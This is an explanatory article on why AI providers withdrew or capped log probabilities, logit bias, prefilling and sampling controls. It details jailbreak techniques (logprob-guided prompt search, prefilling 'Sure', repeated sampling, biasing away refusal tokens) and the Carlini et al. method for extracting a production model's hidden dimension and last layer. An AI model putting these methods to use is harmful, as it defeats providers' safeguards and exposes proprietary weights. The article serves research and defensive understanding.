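# How AI Providers Restricted Log Probabilities, Prefilling and Sampling Controls

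## What a language model API exposes, and why attackers want it

A language model API (application programming interface) lets a developer's program send text to a model on the provider's computers and get the model's answer back. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training produced, stay with the provider. For several years, the larger APIs also let developers see how probable each word of an answer was, forbid or favour particular words, write the opening of the answer themselves, and set how random the choice of words was.

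Providers have since withdrawn much of this access, though unevenly. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that, of the three best-known commercial model families, only OpenAI's GPT still returns token probabilities across several releases. Google's Gemini dropped them at version 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude never offered them. Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October 2026, can reject requests that set the sampling randomness or supply the start of the answer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Attackers had found a use for each of these controls, so security is the obvious explanation for the restrictions, though not the only possible one.

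### One token, from scores to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give it in the form that includes temperature:

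$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token's log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of its probability at $T = 1$. A token with probability 1 has a logprob of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative logprobs.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens is about to answer a request it will probably refuse. For the first token of the answer, "Sorry" has a logit of 4, "Sure" has 2 and "Well" has 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities at temperature 1 are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The logprobs are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. Each is the token's logit minus the same constant, about 4.17, so anyone who sees the logprobs knows the logits up to that constant.

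Temperature divides every logit before the softmax. A value below 1 widens the gaps between tokens' scores and a value above 1 narrows them, but the ranking never changes. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so serving software takes the top-scoring token instead. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, gives a range of 0 to 2.

Truncation then limits which tokens can be sampled. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. With k set to 2, "Well" is removed and "Sure" rises slightly to 11.9%. With p set to 0.8, only "Sorry" remains, so every answer opens with it. Temperature is applied first, so it affects which tokens top-p keeps. At temperature 2,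 "Sorry" has a probability of only 62.9%, so top-p at 0.8 also keeps "Sure", which ends up with 26.9% after rescaling. OpenAI advises developers to change temperature or top-p but not both.

The system then picks one of the surviving tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities. It adds the token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. The same request can therefore produce many different answers. Some variation persists even at temperature zero because, as Chauvin and colleagues explain, other requests in the same batch and differences in hardware make the logits fluctuate slightly.

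Logit bias lets the developer choose a token and a number, which the software adds to the token's logit before applying temperature. At temperature 1, a bias of $b$ multiplies the token's odds by $e^b$, so a bias of 3 on "Sure" multiplies its odds by about 20 and raises its probability from 11.4% to 72.1%. OpenAI accepts values from −100, which in practice bans a token, to 100, which forces it, but the useful range is much narrower. In a worked example for a recipe site, OpenAI found that a bias of 1 often failed to produce the word "microwave", 10 produced it too often, and 5 was about right.

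With prefilling, the developer supplies the first words of the answer and the model continues from there. If those words are "Sure", the scores at the first position stay the same but the model doesn't draw from them, so the 84.4% for "Sorry" no longer matters. The model then computes its next logits for an answer that already begins with "Sure". For ordinary use, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response* recommends an opening brace to get JSON, a structured data format, without a preamble, and a character's name in brackets to keep the model in character during a long role-play.

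| Setting | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing else | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| Top-k of 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p of 0.8 at temperature 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Logit bias of +3 on "Sure" | 26.5% | 72.1% | 1.3% |
| Prefilled "Sure" | no draw | supplied | no draw |

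The table doesn't show when the software calculates the logprobs it reports, which affects their values. By default, vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, calculates them before applying logit bias, temperature or truncation, so every row with a draw would have the same three logprobs. The engine also has a "processed" mode, which reports the values after those adjustments, as an earlier version of its sampler did.

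Most APIs show only the top-k log probabilities, those of the k most likely tokens. (Top-k sampling is a separate setting that limits which tokens the model can pick.) Suppose an API shows only one log probability. If it calculates log probabilities before applying the bias, the developer sees "Sorry" at −0.17 whatever the bias. If it calculates them afterwards, a bias of 3 on "Sure" makes that token the most likely, and the developer sees it at −0.33. The same method works for any other token, and the model-stealing work of March 2024 depended on it.

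APIs that return logprobs usually cap them at 20 per position. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists that limit for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Many APIs return no logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 API providers.

### What the controls offer an attacker

Developers mostly use logprobs to measure confidence. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts headlines by subject and gives "Art" 97% and "Sports" 1% for a headline about a tennis champion who plays in an orchestra. A program can use these numbers to pass doubtful cases to a person. An attacker can use them to tell whether rewording a prompt has brought the model closer to complying, which is hard to see from the answers alone because most attempts end in similar refusals. If a rewording raises the probability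 that the answer starts with "Sure" from 0.1% to 1%, the model still refuses nearly every time, but the logprob has risen from −6.9 to −4.6, so the attacker keeps the change and tries another. The attacker can also score a whole target answer by adding up the logprobs of its tokens. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) automates this search with a program that keeps a list of the best prompts so far. It adds up the logprobs of the target text for each new candidate and drops the candidate as soon as its total falls below that of the worst prompt on the list.

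Logit bias and prefilling let an attacker steer the model's output. A negative bias can suppress the tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "Sorry", but the model can still refuse in other words. Prefilling lets the attacker write the entire opening of the response in a single request. An attacker can also use logit bias to measure the gap between two tokens' logits when the API returns no logprobs. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) sets the temperature to zero and searches for the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token. In the three-token example, the output changes from "Sorry" to "Sure" once the bias passes 2, which is the gap between their logits.

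Sampling controls let an attacker vary a model's responses, which helps because the attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. With a 1% chance per attempt, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution and make unlikely openings to a response more common. The method that *JailbreakRadar* (2024) lists as Generation Exploitation changes only the generation settings and sends the forbidden question unmodified. Its prompts average under 15 tokens, compared with more than 300 for attacks that start from a jailbreak prompt written by a person.

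Temperature control matters less to attackers than it might seem. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request to text models. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the success rate by 0.7% for Claude Opus and by 27.7% for Gemini Pro. The effect was limited because the alterations supplied most of the variety. Attackers also don't need an unusual temperature setting. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), harmful requests with no attack wording rarely succeeded on a single try, but repeating them a hundred times at standard temperature gave substantially higher measured success rates. Some of that rise may come from the scoring method, since a judge that checks only for refusal phrases can count gibberish as a success.

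The simple formula also assumes the same $p$ for every request, though some requests are far harder to get through than others. The result of a long campaign depends on how the hard cases are distributed, and researchers disagree about that. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution, under which the share of requests that still fail after $N$ attempts shrinks as a power of $N$. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues for a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard cases, so the last remaining requests succeed sooner.

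### Jailbreaking, model stealing and distillation

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer it would otherwise refuse. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) defines the attacker's goal as finding a prompt $P$ that draws a response $R$ from the target model such that a judge function returns 1 rather than 0 for the pair $(P, R)$. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which the attacker succeeds. It means little without the name of the judge and the number of attempts, since repeating an attack a hundred times can raise the rate. All the controls can help a jailbreaker, but none is necessary. The attack in *Twenty Queries* uses only the text that the model returns, so removing logprobs would not stop it.

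Model stealing here means recovering a model's parameters, or facts about its internal dimensions, from what the API returns. The attacker may not want harmful answers and can send random text. The attack depends on numerical precision, so logprobs are the most useful feature, and logit bias helps the attacker reach tokens that the API does not list. Setting the temperature to zero helps the attacker find the smallest bias that changes the output token. Prefilling contributes little. The literature also uses the term more broadly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks that aim at fidelity, a copy that behaves like the original on every input, from attacks that aim at accuracy, a copy that only has to perform as well on some task.

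That second aim comes close to distillation, in which someone trains one model on the outputs of another, here without permission. A distiller can use ordinary answers to ordinary questions, in large numbers, and doesn't need the model's parameters or forbidden answers. The model's written reasoning is even more useful because it spells out the steps. Logprobs would enrich the training data by showing other likely tokens at each position as well as the one chosen, and varied sampling yields several answers per question, but distillation requires neither. A provider can therefore remove every control in the table and still sell a distiller the text it wants most.

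A restriction can work against one attack and have no effect on another. If an API returns log probabilities calculated before logit bias is applied, the model's parameters are harder to steal, but jailbreaks that use prefilling still work. Banning prefilling blocks those jailbreaks but does not protect the parameters.

### When a change answers an attack

An attack must come before an API change to have caused it, but that order is far from enough to show that it did, because researchers publish attacks so often that almost any change will follow one. Around September 2023, for instance, OpenAI stopped returning logprobs for tokens in the prompt, which removed the direct way to score a target text. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* reports the change but not the reason for it, which can't be inferred from the date.

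Disclosure is better evidence, since a provider that received a description of the attack before it acted at least had a motive. A reason in the provider's own words is better still. The March 2024 case is among the clearest. Carlini and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, told the affected providers in advance and report that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

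Providers may also restrict these controls for reasons other than security. A model may answer worse at settings far from those it was tuned for. If its reasoning is hidden, logprobs for the reasoning tokens would reveal text the provider meant to hide. Prefilling is also awkward with reasoning models, because a response that begins with the model's reasoning has no natural place for an opening written by the developer. Anthropic's prefilling guide already ruled out prefilling with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers. A new feature may also make a control redundant. For example, OpenAI added a setting that forces output into a given JSON format, while Claude's users had been prefilling a brace to get JSON.

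Regulation may also explain some limits on sampling controls, though less obviously. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has required AI providers to mark generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method that replaces the random number used to pick each token with one derived from a secret key and the preceding words. This kind of watermark requires more than one token to have a real chance of being picked, which is no longer the case when a developer sets the temperature to zero. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older models may not carry the mark reliably when temperature, top-p or top-k is changed from its default.

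Haiku 5.5 carries no such warning, but those same three settings can return an error, according to its release notes. The notes give no reason for the restriction. It could be watermarking, a wish to deny attackers varied samples, or an engineering preference for one well-tested configuration. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which from this evidence.

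## Logit bias, log probabilities and the partial theft of production models

On 3 March 2024 OpenAI changed its API so that the log probabilities it returned no longer reflected logit bias. Developers could still use logit bias to make a token more or less likely. About three months earlier, Carlini and colleagues had warned the company that anyone who combined the two settings could recover the last layer of its models.

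### Reading a hidden logit

An API that returns five log probabilities per position hides nearly all of a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Logit bias brings the hidden tokens into view. The attacker takes the likeliest token as a reference, $R$, and adds a bias $B$ to a target token, $i$, large enough to lift the target into the top five. The API then returns a log probability for each:

$$y_i = z_i + B - \log S, \qquad y_R = z_R - \log S$$

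Here $S$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias. The attacker can't see $S$, but it is the same in both expressions, so subtraction removes it:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

(Carlini and colleagues' paper has the opposite sign on $B$ at this step, which is a misprint.)

Suppose the reference token has a logit of 5 and the target has a logit of −3. Without a bias, the target is about 3,000 times less likely than the reference and doesn't appear in the response. A bias of 10 raises the target's logit to 7. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the API returns log probabilities of about −0.13 for the target and −2.13 for the reference. The target's is 2 higher, and subtracting the bias of 10 gives −8, the original difference between their logits. Other likely tokens would lower both log probabilities by the same amount, so the result would still be −8.

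The attacker learns only the difference between each logit and the reference. These differences are enough to determine the model's probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

With five log probabilities in each response, one request can measure four target tokens against the reference token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests. Carlini and colleagues also got more from each request by giving one token the largest bias, which made the model repeat it, and giving four targets a slightly smaller one. Each repetition added a token to the text, so every position in the response supplied logits for a new prompt.

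The reference token isn't strictly necessary. Finlayson's *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* recovers a token's original probability from its biased probability alone, because a bias of $B$ multiplies the token's odds by $e^B$. In the three-token example of the previous section, a bias of 3 raised "Sure" to 72.1%, or odds of 2.58 to 1. Dividing by $e^3$, about 20.1, gives odds of 0.129 to 1, which correspond to the original probability of 11.4%.

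This works less well when the bias is large, because the reported probabilities then add up to almost 1 and rounding erases the small remainder that the calculation needs. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, a method that used all five values without a reference recovered logits to 11.5 bits of precision. The method with a reference reached 23 bits with fewer than half as many requests, since it didn't have to repeat failed queries.

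Much tighter limits on the two settings would still have left a leak. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that shows only the top token's log probability and allows only a bias of −1 or none. In the three-token example, a bias of −1 on "Sure" raises "Sorry" from 84.4% to 90.9%. If $y$ and $y'$ are the log probabilities of "Sorry" before and after, the probability of "Sure" is

$$p = \frac{e^{\,y - y'} - 1}{e^{-1} - 1}$$

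which again comes to 11.4%. The method takes about one request per logit but is accurate to only about 6 bits, because the change it measures is tiny for unlikely tokens.

### From logits to the last layer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, first turns the prompt into a list of $h$ numbers called the hidden state. The number $h$ is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer is a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary and $h$ columns. Multiplying the hidden state $g(p)$ for a prompt $p$ by this matrix gives the logits:

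$$z = W \cdot g(p)$$

Every logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of the $h$ columns of $W$. In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden dimension of 1, $W$ might have the single column (2, 1, −1). A hidden state of 2 then gives logits of (4, 2, −2), and 3 gives (6, 3, −3). Whatever the prompt, the three logits are a multiple of (2, 1, −1), so they always lie on the same line. Production models work the same way on a larger scale. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and the hidden dimensions of models in the open LLaMA family run from 4,096 to 8,192.

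To find $h$, the attacker collects full logit vectors for many random prompts and makes them the columns of a matrix $Q$. Once there are more than $h$ columns, each new one is a linear combination of earlier ones, so the rank of $Q$ (the number of independent columns) stops growing at $h$. Each logit vector includes an unknown constant, but subtracting the vector's mean removes it and lowers the rank by at most one.

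Rounding errors make it unsafe to count independent columns directly, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition. This writes the matrix as

$$Q = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

where $U$ holds a set of perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how far the data extends along each direction. In exact arithmetic, $h$ singular values would be above zero. In practice the others are merely very small, and the attacker looks for the steepest drop from one value to the next. Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts there was no drop to find, and with more it came at 2,047.

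Their estimate was off by at most one for five of the six open models they tested. The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose hidden dimension of 768 they estimated as 757. The model uses the other eleven directions so faintly that they disappear at its normal numerical precision.

The same decomposition also gives the layer itself in scrambled form, as $U\Sigma = W \cdot G$, where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. No number of requests can fully remove the scrambling, because a model with last layer $W \cdot G$ and hidden states $G^{-1} g(p)$ would give the same outputs. Carlini and colleagues prove that this rules out exact recovery of $W$ for transformers in general. In principle an attacker could narrow $G$ down to a rotation or reflection, but the researchers had no efficient way to solve the equations this requires for models of realistic size.

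### What the attacks recovered

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models, all available on 1 January 2024. The researchers found the hidden dimension of all five, and OpenAI confirmed the results. They extracted the full layer from only the two oldest models. For the other three, they estimated the cost of extraction but did not carry it out, to avoid exposing the weights.

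| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full layer | Error in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not extracted |

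Finding the dimension takes fewer requests because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than $h$ tokens per prompt, not for the whole vocabulary. Even so, finding it for the two GPT-3.5 models took tens of millions of requests. The error is the root mean square difference between the stolen and real weights. For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix differed from the open models' real weights by about 0.02. The researchers could calculate the error only after using the real weights to work out $G$, which an ordinary attacker couldn't do.

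"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" also names Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable, because its API offered the same settings, but reports no extraction from it. The researchers had advance permission to run the extraction only on OpenAI's production models.

Most of each model stayed secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the one before it, since the rest of the network isn't a single linear step. But the hidden dimension hints at a model's total size, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The logits of ada and babbage also revealed that both models used LayerNorm rather than RMSNorm, the other common normalisation method, because subtracting the average logit vector lowered the measured dimension by one, which happens only with LayerNorm.

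Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and tested it on gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The same request could return several slightly different sets of probabilities, perhaps because OpenAI ran copies of the model on different hardware, and a logit vector pieced together from several copies would be wrong. To tell the copies apart, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased. The difference between those tokens' log probabilities doesn't change when other tokens are biased, so it identifies the copy that answered.

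From nearly 6,000 logit vectors, they found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They still guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any faulty vectors would increase the measured dimension. For example, 504 faulty vectors would make 4,096 look like 4,600.

That guess is less certain than the measurement it is based on. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. The measured range also contains 4,608, a multiple of 512, which would fit without assuming any faulty vectors. Carlini and colleagues knew the correct hidden dimensions of two other versions of GPT-3.5 but agreed not to publish them.

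Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters for each token, as most known models with a dimension of 4,096 do. This depends on their guess that the model has that dimension, and they note that the total could be much higher if the model activates only some of its parameters at a time. If both guesses are right, the last layer would have about 410 million parameters, or 6% of the 7 billion.

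### The defences on offer

Removing logit bias would stop the attack outright. Carlini and colleagues explain that Anthropic's models were never exposed because its API never had the setting. But removing it would also take away a tool that developers use to keep output within a fixed set of words or to imitate the effect of further training.

Carlini and colleagues suggested a milder option, replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens. This would be safe only if the list were short or the API ignored it when calculating log probabilities. Otherwise, as Finlayson showed in a note, an attacker could suppress the tokens whose probabilities are already known and so reveal the next batch. If those tokens are banned outright, each new token's true probability is its reported probability multiplied by one minus the banned tokens' total original probability.

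A provider could also change the model. The attack depends on a last layer that is narrower than the vocabulary, so a different design would defeat it, but the provider would have to train a new model and run a much larger final step. It would be easier to pad the last layer with extra dimensions that carry faint random noise, which the researchers did to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide. The padding hides the model's width but doesn't stop an attacker from collecting logits.

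Adding noise to the logits makes an attacker's copy of the layer less accurate, but it also makes the log probabilities less useful to other users. Ordinary compression doesn't prevent the attack, which recovered the same dimension from LLaMA 7B with the same number of prompts whether the weights were stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits.

Limiting the number of biased requests per prompt would require the provider to track every user's queries, and an attacker could spread the work over many accounts. Software that looks for suspicious patterns of requests has often failed against similar attacks.

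The remaining option was to stop developers from using logit bias and log probabilities together. Carlini and colleagues estimated that access to both made the attack ten times cheaper, so this restriction would make the attack more expensive but still possible. OpenAI and Google both adopted it.

### The change of March 2024

Carlini and colleagues first thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on production APIs. They had a working version in November and notified the affected providers in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers published their paper later that month.

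OpenAI still let developers send a logit bias and ask for log probabilities in the same request, but the API now calculated the log probabilities before applying the bias.

There is less evidence for Google's change. Carlini and colleagues report that Google, like OpenAI, limited requests that use both settings, but they don't specify whether Google rejected them or changed the numbers it returned.

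OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), its public list of API updates, has no entry for the change. Developers discovered it from their own results. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer had given a few tokens a bias of 100 so that the top log probabilities would cover only those tokens. After 3 March, the bias still influenced the output, but the top log probabilities were for the tokens the model favoured without it. A reply in another thread, *Logit_bias not working as expected*, said OpenAI made the change because researchers had been able to work out model parameters from the biased values.

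The link between attack and restriction is unusually strong here, because the change removed exactly the number that the attack needed.

### What the change stopped and what it left

The direct attack no longer works because it needs logits for more than $h$ tokens per prompt, which means thousands, and the API now shows only the few that are most likely before any bias is applied. Developers in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* noticed at about the same time that OpenAI had raised the limit from 5 to 20, which is still far too few.

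One gap needed a separate fix, because an API usually reports the log probability of the token it picked as well as those of the top tokens. An attacker could therefore force any token into the output with a bias of 100 and read its original log probability from the response, using one request per token. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?*, OpenAI's API returns −9999 instead of the real value when the chosen token falls outside the top 20. This closes the gap, whether or not OpenAI intended it to.

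Logit bias still changes which token comes out, and this alone leaks information about the logits. The simplest way to recover them is the temperature-zero search from *Language Model Inversion*. Carlini and colleagues improved on it by biasing many tokens in one request. If token $k$ comes out, its logit plus its bias must be at least as large as the same sum for every other token, so a single output narrows the possible range of many logits. Their best version chooses biases that give every token a roughly equal chance of coming out, which makes each output as informative as possible.

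| Method | What the API must return | Requests per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | Top 5 log probabilities, after the bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Bias of −1 or none | Top log probability, after the bias | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Search one token at a time | Chosen token only | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Search many tokens, best version | Chosen token only | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The best search needs about 15 times as many requests as the reference-token method and recovers the logits less precisely, though still accurately enough to be useful. It can't be improved much. OpenAI allowed biases on up to 300 tokens per request, so each response could reveal little more than 8 bits of information. By Carlini and colleagues' formula, 18 bits of precision therefore requires at least 3 requests per logit.

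If the attack became ten times more expensive, as the researchers estimated overall, finding the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost about $2,000 instead of $200, and taking its last layer about $20,000 instead of $2,000. A rival company could easily pay that. These figures are estimates, because the researchers didn't run a full extraction of a production model in this way.

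Finlayson and colleagues estimated that extracting a gpt-3.5-turbo-sized layer with the one-token search would cost $512 with log probabilities and $16,384 without them. The second figure is too low because it is based on eight requests per token. A search that halves the range each time needs 27 requests to narrow a range of 100 to a millionth, which would raise the price to about $55,000. The many-token search is much cheaper, so the lower estimates are a better guide to what the change cost a capable attacker.

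Mitka (2024) presents another algorithm for recovering every logit from logit bias alone, the route that remained open. The algorithm appears in a University of Twente thesis that has the same title as Carlini and colleagues' paper.

An attacker who already had the last layer before March 2024 would need fewer requests to recover each further logit vector. Finlayson and colleagues point out that once the layer is known, about $h$ logits determine the rest. For a model with a dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, each vector would take about 1/24 as many requests. Someone could also publish the layer for others to use, though it would stop being useful as soon as OpenAI changed it.

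The search is also harder if logit bias doesn't work alongside temperature settings. A developer in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* reported that logit bias silently failed on OpenAI's chat interface whenever a request set temperature or top-p. If so, an attacker couldn't combine a bias with a temperature of zero, and would have to use many random samples to estimate the bias that makes two tokens equally likely. But a developer in *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?* appeared to block a word in GPT-4o mini's output at a temperature of zero. Neither report shows that OpenAI intended such a failure as a defence.

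The change did less against the other two kinds of attack. Someone refining a jailbreak could still follow the probability of "Sure" as long as it was among the top 20 tokens. If the token ranked lower, the attacker could no longer use logit bias to read its probability, as *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* had done. The change hardly affected distillation.

Outside auditors also lost a way to check which model an API was running. Finlayson and colleagues had proposed using logit vectors for this. If the logits change but the old last layer could still have produced them, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the old layer couldn't have produced them, the provider has changed that layer. The same test could expose a company that passed off someone else's open model as its own. For these reasons the researchers preferred to call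 the leak a feature, and argued that providers didn't need to change their APIs.

### Numerical precision from 20 log probabilities

Log probabilities can reveal facts about a model even without logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 log probabilities from one request to work out the number format of a model's logits. The format affects the model's speed and running cost, and providers rarely disclose it.

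The method works because a computer's number format can store only certain values. A 16-bit format has at most 65,536 of them, while a 32-bit format has more than four billion, spaced much more closely. A model's logits are always values that its format can store. Converting them to log probabilities subtracts the same constant from each, which shifts them all off those values. The attacker tries adding back different constants until all 20 numbers are again values that some format can store.

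Suppose a number format could store only multiples of 0.25, and a model had only three tokens, with logits of 4, 2.25 and 1. Their log probabilities would be about −0.202, −1.952 and −3.202, which look irregular. Adding 0.202 to each gives 0, −1.75 and −3, all multiples of 0.25. If twenty logits came from a much finer format, a single shift would almost never turn all their log probabilities into multiples of 0.25 by chance. In real formats, the steps get wider as the numbers get larger, but the principle is the same.

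Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware. Gemini 2.0 used 32 bits. The logit format reveals much less than a layer of the model would, and it doesn't show the format of the weights. The March 2024 change doesn't protect it, since the attack works on unbiased log probabilities, but adding a little random noise to the returned values would.

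### Where logit bias still works

OpenAI kept logit bias on its older, non-reasoning models but left it out of its reasoning models. In July 2025 Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, listed logit bias, log probabilities, temperature and top-p among the settings that reasoning models didn't support. The list was the same in August, after Microsoft had added GPT-5 to the page. The page gives no reason for the exclusions, so they can't be treated as further responses to the theft of model layers.

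In May 2026 Microsoft still documented logit bias for other models, but the models that accept it are gradually disappearing. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the original GPT-4. Its October 2026 list of chat models still included the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with no shutdown date for their current versions.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature. OpenAI doesn't mention logit bias in the release notes. Even if the model accepted it, an attacker would see only randomly sampled tokens and would need many requests to learn what one request at temperature zero used to reveal.

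## How log probabilities were capped, withdrawn and sometimes restored

A provider can cap log probabilities, which still lets developers see how confident the model was in its most likely tokens, or withdraw them entirely. OpenAI and Google have each done both, and each has also added log probabilities to models or services that lacked them.

| Date | Service or model | What changed | Known public reason |
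|---|---|---|---|
| About September 2023 | OpenAI completions | No more values for prompt tokens | None |
| About March 2024 | OpenAI chat | Cap raised from 5 to 20 | None |
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | Launched without them | None |
| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | Launched without them | None |
| November 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.1 | Available with reasoning turned off | None |
| September 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Unavailable, as reasoning is always on | None |
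| Around the end of 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Low daily quota | None |
| July 2025 | Gemini on Vertex AI | Official launch, up to 20 alternatives | Help for developers |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Gemini API | Withdrawn | None |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro on Vertex AI | Withdrawn | None |
| From the start | Google's Interactions API | Left out | A simpler API with one answer |
| From the start | Anthropic's Claude | Never offered | None |

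### OpenAI before GPT-5.1

Around September 2023, OpenAI's completions API, which continued a piece of text instead of replying to a message, stopped returning log probabilities for prompt tokens. Before the change, developers could score a 30-token text with one request. Afterward, they had to send 30 requests, each one token longer than the last, and check whether the next token was among the five most likely tokens the API listed.

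The cap on chat models was also five until about March 2024, when OpenAI raised it to 20 and separated log probabilities from logit bias.

The first full withdrawal came with reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and according to a developer in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no OpenAI reasoning model had returned log probabilities since. Another developer, who started the thread, had used log probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as a confidence score for answers based on retrieved documents, but lost them after moving to GPT-5 mini.

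OpenAI's older models still returned log probabilities after GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. Chauvin and colleagues continued collecting them from a 2024 version of GPT-4o until December 2025. Developers who switched to GPT-5 lost access to log probabilities, but could get it back by returning to an older model for as long as OpenAI kept it running.

The API's error message for GPT-5 is that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", as a developer quoted it in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. The message doesn't include a reason for the restriction. The developer who traced the gap back to o1-preview reported that gpt-5-chat, a variant that doesn't reason, had no log probabilities either.

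This developer suspected that OpenAI had found the feature too awkward to keep. To return safe values, OpenAI supposedly ran a second softmax calculation that left out special control tokens and masked the score of any chosen token outside the top 20. OpenAI's API returns −9999 for such tokens, which is consistent with masking. The thread contains no evidence that OpenAI dropped log probabilities because of the extra calculation.

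### The reasoning-effort rule

OpenAI partly reversed the withdrawal in November 2025 with GPT-5.1, which returned log probabilities when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Reasoning effort controls how many reasoning tokens a model writes before its answer, and "none" turns reasoning off. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 accepted only low, medium and high. One developer in the forum thread on GPT-5.2 remarked that OpenAI hadn't listed the return of log probabilities among GPT-5.1's new features.

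According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept temperature, top-p and log probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none", and return an error if a request includes any of them at a higher effort. The original GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano return an error for these parameters at every effort setting. *Using GPT-5.4* applies the GPT-5.2 rule to GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

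GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both default to a reasoning effort of "none", so a request that doesn't mention reasoning can include log probabilities. OpenAI also recommended "none" to developers moving from GPT-4.1, who could therefore keep using log probabilities. But it at first directed developers who used GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5 mini, one of the models that always reject the log probabilities setting.

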